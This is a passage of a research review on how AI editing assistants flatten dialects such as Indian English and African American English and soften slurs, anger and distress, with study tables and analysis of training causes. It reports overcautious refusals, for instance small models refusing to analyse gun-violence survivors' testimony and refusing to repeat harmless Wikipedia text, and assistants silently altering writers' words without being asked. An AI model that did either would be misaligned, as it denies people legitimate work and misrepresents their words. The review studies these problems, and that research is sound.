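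Using AI moved Indians' writing towards unaided American writing (d = 0.22) more than it moved Americans' writing towards unaided Indian writing (d = 0.12). Both effects are small, but they fit a shift towards American style better than a shift by both groups towards a midpoint.

There is reasonable evidence that the suggestions did more than correct the Indian writers' grammar. Agarwal and colleagues ran a grammar checker over all the texts and found that AI reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups. In the Indian texts, the reduction was small enough that it could be due to chance. But a grammar checker may itself count features of Indian English as errors.

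The content changed too. One participant writing without AI described Diwali as a time to worship the goddess Laxmi and light earthen lamps, while another writing with AI mentioned "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". A biryani in the Malabar style, with raita and lemon pickle, appeared in a text written without AI, while one written with AI described a biryani with "rich flavors and spices". Different people wrote these texts, so the pairs illustrate the pattern but are weak evidence for it. An editor is less likely to cause this kind of loss because a finished draft already contains such details, whereas AI supplied about half of the characters in the Indian participants' texts in the experiment.

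### African American English

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) covers a single variety in more depth. It uses 17,479 tweets from accounts that earlier research had linked to African American users by location. Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into Standard American English and then back into African American English (AAE). Three native speakers checked 2,000 of the resulting sets. The paper then ran two kinds of test on six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, neither of which involved editing text.

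In the first, the researchers cut each tweet in two and asked which of two endings best continued the opening. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", the choice was between "Imma stay in my room" and "I'm going to stay in my room", and five of the six models chose the second. Over all the tweets, they chose the standard ending this often:

| Model | After a standard opening | After an AAE opening |
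|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Medium | 79.9% | 69.6% |
| Phi-4 | 79.1% | 59.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 71.0% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.0% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 66.3% | 36.6% |

Four models favoured the standard ending even when the tweet had begun in AAE. DeepSeek-R1 chose the two endings about equally often, and Gemma 3 usually chose the AAE ending. The four majorities are mostly modest and depend on where the researchers cut the tweets. With a different cut, Phi-4 chose the AAE ending 60.1% of the time after an AAE opening, up from 40.1%. The researchers attribute this to the join, where an ending from the other version can repeat or omit a word and make the model less likely to choose it for reasons unrelated to dialect.

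They therefore give more weight to the probability that each model assigned to the two endings. All six models assigned a higher probability to the standard ending after an AAE opening, and a related score showed the same preference wherever the tweets were split. But these tweets are informal in ways that have nothing to do with AAE grammar. One ends "it Would Hang Upp", and a model that assigns a higher probability to "up" is favoring the correct spelling. In another, the translation turned "bull ish", a thinly disguised swear word, into "nonsense". The preference for the standard version is partly a preference for tidy and polite text, and the scores do not separate that from a preference for standard grammar.

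The researchers also sorted the tweets by grammatical feature. In every model the lean was strongest for clause-level constructions, especially negative concord, in which several negative words express a single negation ("ain't nobody"). It was weaker for auxiliary forms such as "we was" and for habitual "be", which marks a regular activity ("he be working"). Tweets with negative concord may differ from the rest in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the construction itself causes the effect. A causal link would be unsurprising, though, since generations of schoolteachers have marked double negatives as wrong.

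The second test asked the models to label each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. A model that reads both dialects equally well should usually give a tweet and its translation the same label. The simple agreement rate, called Dialect Group Invariance (DGI), has an obvious weakness: the label may change because the translation altered the meaning. The audit's conditional version (cDGI) uses the back-translation to screen for this:

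1. Keep only tweets whose back-translation the native speakers judged to be natural AAE.
2. Of these, keep only the tweets for which the model gives the original and the back-translation the same label. If something went missing in translation, the label will often have changed by this point.
3. Calculate the share of the remaining tweets for which the standard version also gets that label.

In symbols, with *y* for the label and applied to the tweets that pass step 1:

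cDGI = P(*y*(AAE) = *y*(standard) | *y*(AAE) = *y*(back-translated AAE))

A score of 1 would mean that switching dialect never changed the label.

| Model | DGI | cDGI |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.849 | 0.866 |
| Phi-4 | 0.814 | 0.827 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.795 | 0.815 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.780 | 0.792 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 0.491 | 0.583 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.468 | 0.525 |

Even after screening, Gemma 3 changed its label for 13% of tweets and Llama for 48%. Screening raised the scores by less than 0.1, so translation errors of the kind it catches explain only a small part of the disagreement. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama had the two lowest scores partly because they were unreliable, often changing their label between two AAE versions of the same tweet. Testing two standard paraphrases of each tweet would have been a useful control, showing how often a label changes when the wording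 changes within one dialect.

It is unclear how much of this applies to editing. A model writes an edited text one token at a time, so if it expects standard forms, it could easily replace the writer's forms with them. But an editing model has the writer's words to copy, while a model that continues a tweet has only the opening. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found a similar preference in reward models, which makes it more likely that assistants favour standard forms in other tasks too. The labelling results raise a separate worry, because a model that misjudges whether an AAE text is angry or joking is less likely to preserve its tone.

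### When models try to write in dialect

An assistant can also get a variety wrong by overdoing it. The best-known evidence is from 2024, when *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* compared ten varieties. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 roughly 50 informal messages in each and counted ten distinctive features per variety in the messages and in the replies. Relative to the messages, the replies contained:

| Variety of the message | Features in replies, as a share of those in messages |
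|---|---|
| Standard American | 78% |
| Standard British | 72% |
| Indian | 16% |
| Nigerian | 13% |
| Kenyan | 10% |
| Irish | 4% |
| African American, Scottish, Singaporean | 3% each |
| Jamaican | 2% |

The table covers replies, not edits, and a person in Chicago who answers a letter from Kingston would not normally write back in Jamaican English. The table mostly shows which English the model used by default. Its last row is also weak evidence about the Caribbean, because it is based on only 51 features in the Jamaican messages and one in the replies.

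The researchers then told the models to match the style of each message, and native speakers rated the results. They found GPT-3.5's imitations 9% more stereotyping than its ordinary replies and thought they showed less understanding of the message. GPT-4's imitations showed better comprehension but were 18% more stereotyping than GPT-3.5's. One Singaporean said some "super exaggerated Singlish" was "slightly cringeworthy". Others were pleased, including a Nigerian who was glad that ChatGPT was almost "responding like people like me".

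Both models are now old, but exaggeration persists. In the 2026 audit, the three AAE speakers read continuations that the six models had written for 200 AAE openings. They flagged 35.2% of the continuations from the unmodified models as exaggerated. The speakers belonged to the research team but did not know which continuations came from a modified model. An assistant asked to "keep my Singlish" might therefore add a "lah" the writer never used. IER would miss this addition because it counts what disappears.

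Text with many dialect features isn't necessarily convincing, either. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write Australian, Indian and Northern British English. The training method that optimized most aggressively for a dialect-feature reward did not produce the writing that human judges found most dialectal.

Models seem to handle the vocabulary and spelling of a variety better than its grammar. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) used leading models to convert conversations from Standard American English into eight other national varieties. The models applied lists of words and spellings well but tended to fall back on standard grammar even when given explicit instructions, so the researchers gave them the grammar rules one at a time. Linguists who were native speakers also advised that, depending on the variety, up to 90% of the grammatical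 features in a standard reference database should not appear in an AI's replies. That advice is about the assistant's own voice, so it gives no reason to remove those features from a letter the assistant is editing, where they belong to the writer.

Models can also carry out a task in Arabic without using the right dialect. In *Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM* (2025), native speakers gave AceGPT, an Arabic chat model, 90% for carrying out the task and 29% for correct Saudi dialect. The paper's own model, trained on the dialect, scored 92% for the task and 69% for dialect. The models were again writing from scratch.

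An assistant has to recognise a variety before it can respect it, and even strong models do this unreliably. Oh and colleagues asked 17 models to identify the variety used in their converted conversations, and the best averaged around 70%. The models tended to mistake Irish, Scottish and Indian English for British, and Canadian and Philippine English for American. Such mistakes would affect an edit even if the assistant were trying to keep the writer's English. If it took a letter from Cork for one from London, it might keep "colour" but replace "hot press", the Irish name for a linen cupboard, as an error.

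## What happens to slurs, anger and distress in the text?

AI assistants often replace slurs and swear words with milder language without being asked, but they seldom refuse the task outright. How much they soften the text varies widely between models. Most of the evidence comes from small models released in 2024 and 2025, and much of it concerns tasks similar to editing rather than editing itself.

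### Softening that nobody requested

Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, collected 599 expressions from slang and standard dictionaries, including slurs against Black, gay and transgender people and insults for women. They found 23,347 sentences on the web containing these expressions and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, paraphrase each one three times. The prompt was only "Paraphrase the following sentence", with no instruction to tone anything down.

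Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics then rated a sample of the originals, each with one of its paraphrases, without knowing which was which. They used four levels: formal or polite (1), informal (2), derogatory (3) and taboo (4). The sensitivity shift for a level is the average change among sentences that started there:

Shift for level *c* = sum of (paraphrase's level − *c*) ÷ number of paraphrases

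A negative shift means the paraphrases were milder than the original. For example, in one line of the complaint letter, the floor manager calls the writer "dirty villager". A rater might put that line at level 3, because it contains an insult, and the paraphrase "made an inappropriate remark" at level 1, a shift of −2. If two other paraphrases kept the insult and stayed at level 3, the average shift for the line would be −2 ÷ 3, or about −0.67.

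The experts' ratings gave these results:

| Level of the original | Paraphrases that stayed at that level | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite | 87.1% | +0.16 |
| Informal | 51.8% | −0.38 |
| Derogatory | 37.9% | −0.87 |
| Taboo | 15.6% | −1.7 |

Derogatory sentences dropped by nearly one level and taboo sentences by nearly two. About half of the taboo sentences came out merely informal.

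Part of this pattern comes from the scale itself. A taboo sentence can only be rated lower and a polite one only higher, so careless rating alone would produce shifts in these directions. But it would also move about as many sentences up as down between any two levels, and a statistical test firmly rejected careless rating as the sole explanation.

Another weakness of the scale is that it lists "dialect grammar" as an example of informal language, so a paraphrase that turned a harmless sentence in AAE into Standard American English could count as a drop in sensitivity. The drops from the derogatory and taboo levels are therefore better evidence of softening than the drop from the informal level.

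A more serious objection is that any paraphrase must change words, and the study had no human paraphrases for comparison. Chen and Chen help answer it by comparing AI polishing with translation into German and back, which rewords a text without trying to improve it. They tested how well a trained classifier's scores still matched human ratings of the original messages. After polishing by Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation for toxicity fell to 42% of its original value. After translation, the correlations for toxicity and the five other social signals they measured stayed at 89% or more of their original values. Llama changed more of the text than translation did, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. Llama also deleted the profanity from 82% of the messages that contained any.

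Qwen3-14B, given the same request, kept at least 94% of every signal, largely because it edited lightly. Even a small model can therefore polish a message without hiding how hostile it is. Across all the models and prompts, changing an extra 10% of tokens removed about 9.7 percentage points of the toxicity signal. By that estimate, the strict grammar-only request would remove about 2 to 6 points. Neither experiment includes a commercial assistant from 2026.

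### Anger and distress

Softening offensive words is different from removing emotion. When Llama polished people's written reactions to news stories, the classifier detected more distress in them, and the increase was largest for the calmest writers. Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI revisions of the student essays on self-driving cars roughly doubled the emotional language, both positive and negative. Neither set of texts was testimony about the writer's own trauma.

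*Writing Tools*, the editing feature Apple builds into its devices, can make anger sound milder or stronger. *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy* (2025) lists the feature's rewrites of sentences labelled as angry. The "professional" setting changed "I am feeling grouchy" to "I am experiencing a state of discontent", which sounds milder. It also changed "I felt anger at the end of a telephone call" to "I experienced intense anger at the conclusion of a telephone conversation", which sounds stronger. Both rewrites sound stiff and bureaucratic.

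Counting emotion words can be a misleading way to measure distress. If an assistant smooths "I cried in the bathroom only" into "I found this very upsetting", the count goes up because "upsetting" names a feeling, but the original is much better evidence of distress.

### Quoted insults, reclaimed words and hostile claims

Ferrara and colleagues don't report the sensitivity shift separately for sentences that attack someone and sentences that report an attack, because they chose sentences for the expressions they contained, not for how the writer used them. But an editor that softens offensive words wherever they appear will soften them in complaints too. If it replaces a racial slur with "an offensive term", the complaint no longer shows that the abuse was racial, which may decide whether discrimination law applies.

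One of the study's examples shows what can happen to a reclaimed word. The original sentence greets someone with "Hey" and the f-word, a slur for gay men, then asks about the HIV risk to "the person getting his dick sucked". The greeting was probably friendly. In the 1990s, readers of Dan Savage's American sex-advice column opened their letters this way at his invitation, to reclaim the word. GPT-4o mini's three paraphrases began "Hello, individual", "Hey, individual" and "Hey there". Two also replaced the question's crude wording, one with "receiving oral sex". The paraphrases kept the medical question, but a letter from one gay man to another now sounds clinical.

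Softening hostile text can remove the insults and leave the claim. *From Notepad AI to Social Media* (2026) reports that rewriting harmful comments in a different style often made their emotion more neutral or positive while preserving their content. The paper presents this as a way to reduce emotional harm, and it may be one for readers who would otherwise face a stream of abuse. But if the content is a demand to drive a family out, the rewrite is still harmful because it keeps that demand.

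Research on "detoxification", which means rewriting toxic text in neutral words, has a similar gap. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes a competition in which systems had to do this while keeping as much of the meaning as possible. The competition covered explicit toxicity and excluded sarcasm and coded hate speech. A system that turned "Get those filthy parasites off our street" into "Those residents should leave our street" (an invented example) would remove the toxic words and keep the meaning, as the task requires, but the writer would still want the residents gone.

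Politer wording also makes hostile writers harder to find. Chen and Chen simulated a moderator who uses a classifier to look for the most hostile tenth of senders when half of all senders polish their messages. The classifier found 73% of the hostile senders who had written unaided and 6% of those who had polished their messages. Softening a message clearly doesn't make its sender less hostile, though whether the assistant has helped disguise that hostility is a separate question.

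### Why a refusal is easier to deal with

GPT-4o mini refused only 232 of the 70,041 paraphrases, about one in 300. A refusal is annoying, but the writer knows about it, still has the original wording and can try another tool. If the model silently softens the text instead, nothing shows the writer that a word is gone. Someone who asked for better grammar may check the verbs and overlook a missing insult, especially in a long statement. This worry is reasonable but untested, since none of these experiments measured how often writers notice such changes.

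The recipient can't easily undo the softening either. When Chen and Chen retrained their classifier on polished messages, it recovered only 39% of the lost toxicity signal. A language model told that AI had polished the messages recovered 6%. Recovery is hard because polishing can make messages of very different hostility nearly alike. In one pair of comments, the classifier's toxicity scores fell from 0.33 and 0.93 to 0.04 and 0.01, so the more hostile writer came out looking slightly milder. One edit in that pair turned "some drunk moron will start another one soon" into "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs".

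Models refuse more often in some settings. Llama declined to polish 7.5% of the messages in the toxicity set, and almost all of those it refused were among the most hostile. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) also reports that models sometimes refused to edit hateful or offensive human-written posts.

Even harmless text can trigger a refusal. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), Dai, Lurie and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek in mid-2025 to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social topics without editing them. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9%. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, but the rates also changed without announcement. GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 started refusing text about medication abortion in early September. A writer working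 on either subject could have had a request refused that had worked a month earlier.

### Accounts of violence and abuse

The closest evidence on testimony comes from interview analysis rather than editing. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) used two small Llama models to list the themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence in the Washington, DC area. The models refused 44% of the requests on average, and refusals left out up to 65% of what some of the men had described.

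Violence was the most common reason given for a refusal. Some refusals included a statement that the model would not discuss content that "promotes or glorifies violence", even though the men were describing how they had been hurt. Explicit language and AAE, especially the n-word, almost guaranteed a refusal, although the men were not using the word as an insult. The human researchers who read the same interviews did not have this difficulty.

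These models have 1 and 8 billion parameters, and larger assistants may refuse far less. It is also unclear how much the dialect itself contributed to the refusals, because the study did not test the same passages in standard English without the slur. Still, the study shows that a safety filter can treat a victim's account of violence as an endorsement of it.

A refusal can hurt a writer who is already distressed. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) interviewed people who had turned to AI for mental health support. They often took a refusal as a sign of whether they had done something wrong, and they preferred wording that presented the refusal as a limit of the system. A mental health professional in the study thought a hopeless person might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". A survivor who pastes in a police statement and gets a refusal could easily draw the same conclusion.

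An assistant may also do the edit and add a warning or a list of helplines. There is little evidence on this. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), people commented on AI advice about abuse carried out through phones and other technology. The paper suggests that safety warnings may help survivors feel their caution is justified or keep them from doing something dangerous, but participants also found some replies overwhelmingly long. Someone who wants a statement proofread has asked for less than someone who wants advice, so a short warning after the edit seems easier to defend than a long one. None of these studies compared the two, or had an assistant edit a survivor's own account.

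### Does dialect make a text seem more hostile?

Concern about dialect and toxicity detection goes back to 2019, when Maarten Sap and colleagues examined widely used collections of tweets that people had labelled for hate speech. The labels were correlated with features of AAE, and models trained on them learned the same association. Tweets in AAE were up to twice as likely as others to get an "offensive" label. When the researchers told the human labellers which dialect a tweet was probably in, the labellers called fewer of the AAE tweets offensive. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, review this and later work, and argue that safety systems judge the form of a message when they should judge what it does. (Two of the three work for a company called Tuteliq.)

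Newer models still show the pattern. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on matched texts in AAE and Standard American English. Twenty of the pairs were short messages expressing frustration or confrontation. On average, the models labeled the AAE version angry 15 percentage points more often than the Standard American English version, and toxic 9 points more often. All 19 models labeled the AAE versions angry more often, and 18 labeled them toxic more often.

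The difference in anger was statistically significant for only nine of the models, so the agreement between them is more convincing than any single result. Twenty messages is also a small sample, and Törnberg made the AAE versions by applying a list of grammatical features, so they may differ from what an AAE speaker would write.

The largest gap was in professionalism. In 15 pairs of self-introductions, models judged the AAE versions professional in tone 77 percentage points less often than the standard versions. Llama 4 Maverick judged 94% of the standard versions professional and none of the AAE versions. If an assistant treats AAE as almost inherently unprofessional, it interprets "make this more professional" as a request to remove the dialect.

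*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) seems to show the opposite. In the study, two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B, were asked to continue sentences from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. The models almost never refused when the instruction was in AAE or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, but they refused more often when it was in standard English and the user claimed to be Black.

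But the dialect was only in the instruction, not in the text the models were working on. The AAE instruction also began with a request for help, "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", which the plain standard instruction did not include, so dialect was not the only difference between them. Taken together with the interviews with gun violence survivors, the results still suggest that refusals depend more on explicit words, such as a slur or a stated identity, than on grammar. Törnberg's results suggest that judgments of tone depend on grammar as well. A writer of AAE may therefore have less reason to worry about a refusal than about an edit based on a misreading.

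### Reclaimed slurs

Sabadin and colleagues give two test sentences from HateCheck, a 2021 collection for testing hate-speech detectors: "We fought hard for queer rights" and "That's only natural for a queer like you". HateCheck's creators tested four detectors, which correctly classified only about 18 to 40% of the harmless uses of reclaimed slurs but almost all of the harmless swearing, such as "That's a great fucking idea". An AI editor could still delete the swear word, since Llama removed most profanity when it polished messages.

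In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested more recent systems on 300 social media posts containing the n-word, the f-word or the b-word (an insult for women). At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. The researchers used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, to compare the majority view with the output of four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, and four moderation systems. Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best reached 0.04.

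WildGuard, one of the moderation systems, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. It also flagged almost every derogatory use, so it was reacting to the slur and hardly to the context. The comparison is a little unfair, because its makers designed it to check requests to chatbots, not free-standing posts.

Explaining the difference between reclaimed and derogatory use in the prompt improved the labels of GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but worsened those of Llama 3 and another general-purpose model. ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, improved the most on a combined measure of accuracy for reclaimed uses, from 0.45 to 0.64. But it did so by becoming more lenient towards both kinds of use, which increases the risk of missing real abuse. Similarly, an instruction such as "keep reclaimed slurs" could lead an editing assistant to keep derogatory slurs too if it can't tell which ones are reclaimed.

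The low agreement partly reflects disagreement among the people. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), 21 community members judged the posts. On a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, their agreement was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. A majority vote among people who agree so little is an unreliable standard for scoring the systems, particularly for the n-word, where they seemed to do worst.

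Much of the disagreement comes from missing context. The annotators judged short posts without knowing who wrote them, and said separately whether they would report a post if its author belonged to the community and if its author did not. For the n-word and the f-word, scores from Perspective API, an older toxicity detector, fitted the answers for an outsider better, so in effect it scored a Black writer's use of the n-word more like an outsider's. A moderator often can't find out who wrote a post, but an editing assistant is usually talking to the writer and can ask.

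## Why do assistants standardise and soften what they edit?

Safety training probably explains part of why assistants soften offensive words, but it doesn't explain the loss of dialect well. The evidence suggests that the text models learn from and the later training that turns them into assistants contribute more to that loss. No study seems to have compared edits by the same model with and without safety training, so nobody knows how much it contributes.

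### Four explanations and what they predict

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| **Training data:** most of the text a model learns from is in standard English | The bias exists straight after pretraining and is worst for the rarest varieties |
| **Ratings:** raters and reward models prefer polished standard prose | The bias grows during preference training and affects harmless dialect as well as insults |
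| **Safety training:** developers penalise offensive words wherever they occur | Slurs and swear words disappear, even from quotations, while "kindly" and "discuss about" stay |
| **Regeneration:** the model writes the whole text afresh instead of changing marked words | Changes appear in places that needed none, and there are fewer if the model has to copy the rest |

All four explanations could be true at once. In the smooth rewrite of the complaint letter, safety training might explain why "dirty villager" became "an inappropriate remark", and ratings might explain why "do the needful" became "take the necessary action".

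### How little dialect the training data contain

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 large collections of pretraining text for AAE, which over 30 million people speak. In most of the collections, a classifier labelled between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents as AAE. Three AAE speakers checked samples of the labelled texts from one collection, C4, and recognised AAE in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names. The true shares may therefore be even lower, although the classifier could also have missed some AAE.

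Filtering makes the shortage worse. One of C4's two versions leaves out every page containing a word from a blocklist. By the paper's counts, this shrank the whole collection by about 8% but removed 37% of the AAE documents. The blocklist is a crude safety measure applied before training, so the data and safety explanations overlap here.

American English has a similar advantage over British English. In the six pretraining collections that *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* examined, American spellings made up 73 to 87% of the matched pairs. Across 21 public datasets for later training, 76% of the forms were American, and the share was highest in preference data for safety, at 87%. Safety training could therefore teach American English as a side effect, but the paper does not test that.

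Sourati and colleagues are only partly convincing when they argue in their review that predicting the next token favours common expressions and smooths over rare ones. A model learns to predict what comes next in a particular context, and after "Respected Sir, kindly do the" the most likely word is surely "needful". Having little training data in a dialect should make a model worse at it, but doesn't by itself explain why the model would replace dialect already in the text.

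### The same models before and after tuning

Developers sometimes release the base model, which has only gone through pretraining, alongside the tuned version that people chat with. Both learned from the same pretraining text, so any difference between them must come from the tuning.

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) tested base and tuned versions of Llama 3 in two sizes. They gave each model about 500 words of a human text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with the writer's own continuation. The texts included podcasts, fiction, news and academic writing. The base models used most grammatical features at roughly human rates. The tuned models, which also included GPT-4o, used two to five times as many clauses like "leaning on his agility" as the human writers did, and up to twice as many abstract nouns like "destruction".

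This is strong evidence that tuning creates much of the dense, noun-heavy style. But Meta's tuning of Llama 3 combined several kinds of training, and Reinhart and colleagues say they cannot determine the cause more precisely.

*Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the effects of each training stage on dialect. The researchers used ten families of open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of tuning. They wrote 287 requests for help in Standard American English and in six other varieties, then measured how closely the models' replies matched the user's variety. A score of 1 means the replies to the two versions of a request differed as much as the requests did, and 0 means the replies did not differ.

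Preference training made models match British spelling less in nine of the ten families and informal English less in all ten. In OLMo-2-7B, for example, the score for British spelling fell from 0.171 in the base model to 0.120 after instruction tuning and 0.058 after preference training. Replies to formal requests stayed more formal throughout.

AAE followed a different course because its score was already very low before tuning. The base version of OLMo-2-7B scored only 0.022, and instruction tuning brought that close to zero. The varieties also ranked in the same order before any tuning, with British English at the top and stigmatised varieties at the bottom. This supports the data explanation for the ranking, while tuning lowered the scores overall.

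The tuned models could still produce African American English (AAE). When the researchers asked for a reply in AAE, OLMo-2-7B used its features at 57% of the rate in authentic text, compared with about 1% without that request. Replying in standard English is therefore largely a default tendency, which an instruction can partly override.

The study is limited as evidence about editing. Its scores exclude words that a reply copied from the request, because repeating someone's phrase is not the same as adopting their dialect. But a faithful editor mostly copies the writer's words, so a model that scored zero could still edit well.

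### Which stage narrows the output?

Other comparisons measure how much a model's answers vary when it responds to the same prompt many times. They don't measure whether its edits make different writers sound alike, but a model with only one way of saying something is likely to use it in every writer's text.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three versions of Olmo 3 through tuning. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a share of the base model's diversity.

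| Version | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (skips the first two stages) | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training with different data. Think's instruction tuning used text from only two other models, which may be why it lost so much variety at that stage. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct started from the instruction-tuned version of Think. It still shows that preference training need not be the main cause, and that a model can lose variety simply by imitating other models.

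*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) also found that no single training stage was responsible. It measured how widely a model's text can branch. Instruction tuning narrowed this range more than preference training did in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 (42% against 21%), but preference training narrowed it more in the 13-billion version (26% against 15%).

Tuning often narrows a model's output, but some evidence points the other way. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared four base models with their tuned versions, found no statistically significant increase in stylistic divergence, and concluded that tuning does not make the problem worse. But the changes ranged from a 14% fall to a rise of nearly 1,200%, so the test was too noisy to rule out a large effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes the better objection that some models are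 more varied than the text they should resemble.

### Do reward models prefer standard English?

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used rules to convert the prompts and answers from mainstream American English into African American English, then had the models score both versions.

All 17 reward models were worse at picking the better answer in African American English (AAE) than in mainstream English. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model scored the refusal higher in mainstream English but scored the answer "1234" higher in AAE.

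The reward models also scored the mainstream version of an answer higher than the AAE version, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. Even when the prompt was in AAE, all 17 models scored a mainstream answer higher (0.34 to 0.85). Training an assistant on these scores would push it towards standard English, whichever dialect the user wrote in.

The results were much less clear for 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions. Six reward models favoured the mainstream text, nine favoured the AAE text and two showed no clear preference. The conversion rules may partly explain the difference. They changed spelling as well as grammar, and one converted answer contains "uploat" for "upload", which a reward model could reasonably treat as a typing error. But the human-written texts were mostly tweets and had no prompts, so they were unlike what reward models normally score. The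 study makes a bias against AAE plausible, but does not show how strong it is for AAE that people actually write. It also scored an assistant's answers, and nobody has run the same test on edits of a user's draft.

Raters may favour standard wording without having any opinion about dialect. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. The raters tended to give the higher score for helpfulness to the answer that a base model found more probable. The paper describes this as a preference for familiar text and models a rating as:

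reward = true quality + α × log(probability under the base model)

The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the base model, where zero would mean that familiarity made no difference. Standard wording is usually more probable than dialect, so it should benefit from this bias towards familiar text, but this is an inference because the study did not look at dialect. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not remove the bias.

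### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

Suppose raters compare two edits that are identical except that one says "kindly send the file" and the other says "please send the file". They choose "please" 55 times out of 100. (The numbers are invented.) This is nearly a tie, but preference training can turn it into a strong tendency:

1. The raters' odds in favour of "please" are 55 to 45, or about 1.22.
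2. A reward model that reproduces their choices scores "please" higher by the logarithm of 1.22, which is 0.20.
3. Training then shifts the assistant towards the higher score. A setting called β controls the penalty for moving away from the original model, and a smaller β means a weaker penalty.

If training reaches its mathematical optimum, the result is:

new odds = old odds × 1.22^(1/β)

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the general form of this rule and reports that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. Training therefore typically raises the odds of 1.22 to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the assistant would write "please" after training, from two starting points.

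| β | Odds multiplied by | "Please" started at 50% | "Please" started at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 55% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% | 36% |
| 0.01 | about 520 million | almost 100% | almost 100% |

At a β of 1, the assistant would reproduce the raters' split. At 0.1, if 55% of raters favour one answer, the assistant would give it 88% of the time. If 80% favour it, Slocum and colleagues calculate that the assistant would give it 99.9999% of the time.

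The last column is closer to editing. Because the draft already says "kindly", a model might copy the word 99% of the time before preference training, and moderate optimisation does less damage. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a similar result for agreeing with the user, where weak optimisation shifts behaviour most when the original model was undecided. A writer's own words therefore offer some protection, but the table suggests that strong optimisation can overcome it.

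Real training usually stops before the optimum, and raters judge whole answers instead of single words. Still, a similar effect does occur in practice. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model with direct preference optimization and asked it for short stories about a doctor, it kept giving the doctor the same name. The same process may remove "kindly", but this is an inference, because nobody seems to have measured how raters choose between the two words.

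Kou and colleagues offer some direct evidence about dialect. They compared how much each training step raised the probability of a reply in the user's variety with how much it raised that of an otherwise identical standard reply. After adjusting for how likely each reply already was, they found that preference training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish in all ten families. However, they chose this test after seeing some results. The analysis they had planned beforehand pointed the same way in nine families but gave a clear result in only two.

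### What safety training can and can't explain

The evidence that safety training makes assistants soften text is strongest for offensive words. Reinhart and colleagues found that tuned models used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as human writers did. Ferrara and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that toxic output on a standard test fell from 6.48% with GPT-3.5 to 0.73% with GPT-4. Developers clearly train models to avoid such language, and a model that has learned to avoid a word in its own answers could easily avoid it when editing a user's letter too.

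But these figures concern text that the models composed themselves, and the second compares two different models. Ferrara and colleagues tested softening in only one tuned model and did not compare it with an untuned version. Ratings could also produce softening, since a rater who sees two edits may prefer the politer one. The evidence is consistent with safety training causing some of the softening, but it does not show how much.

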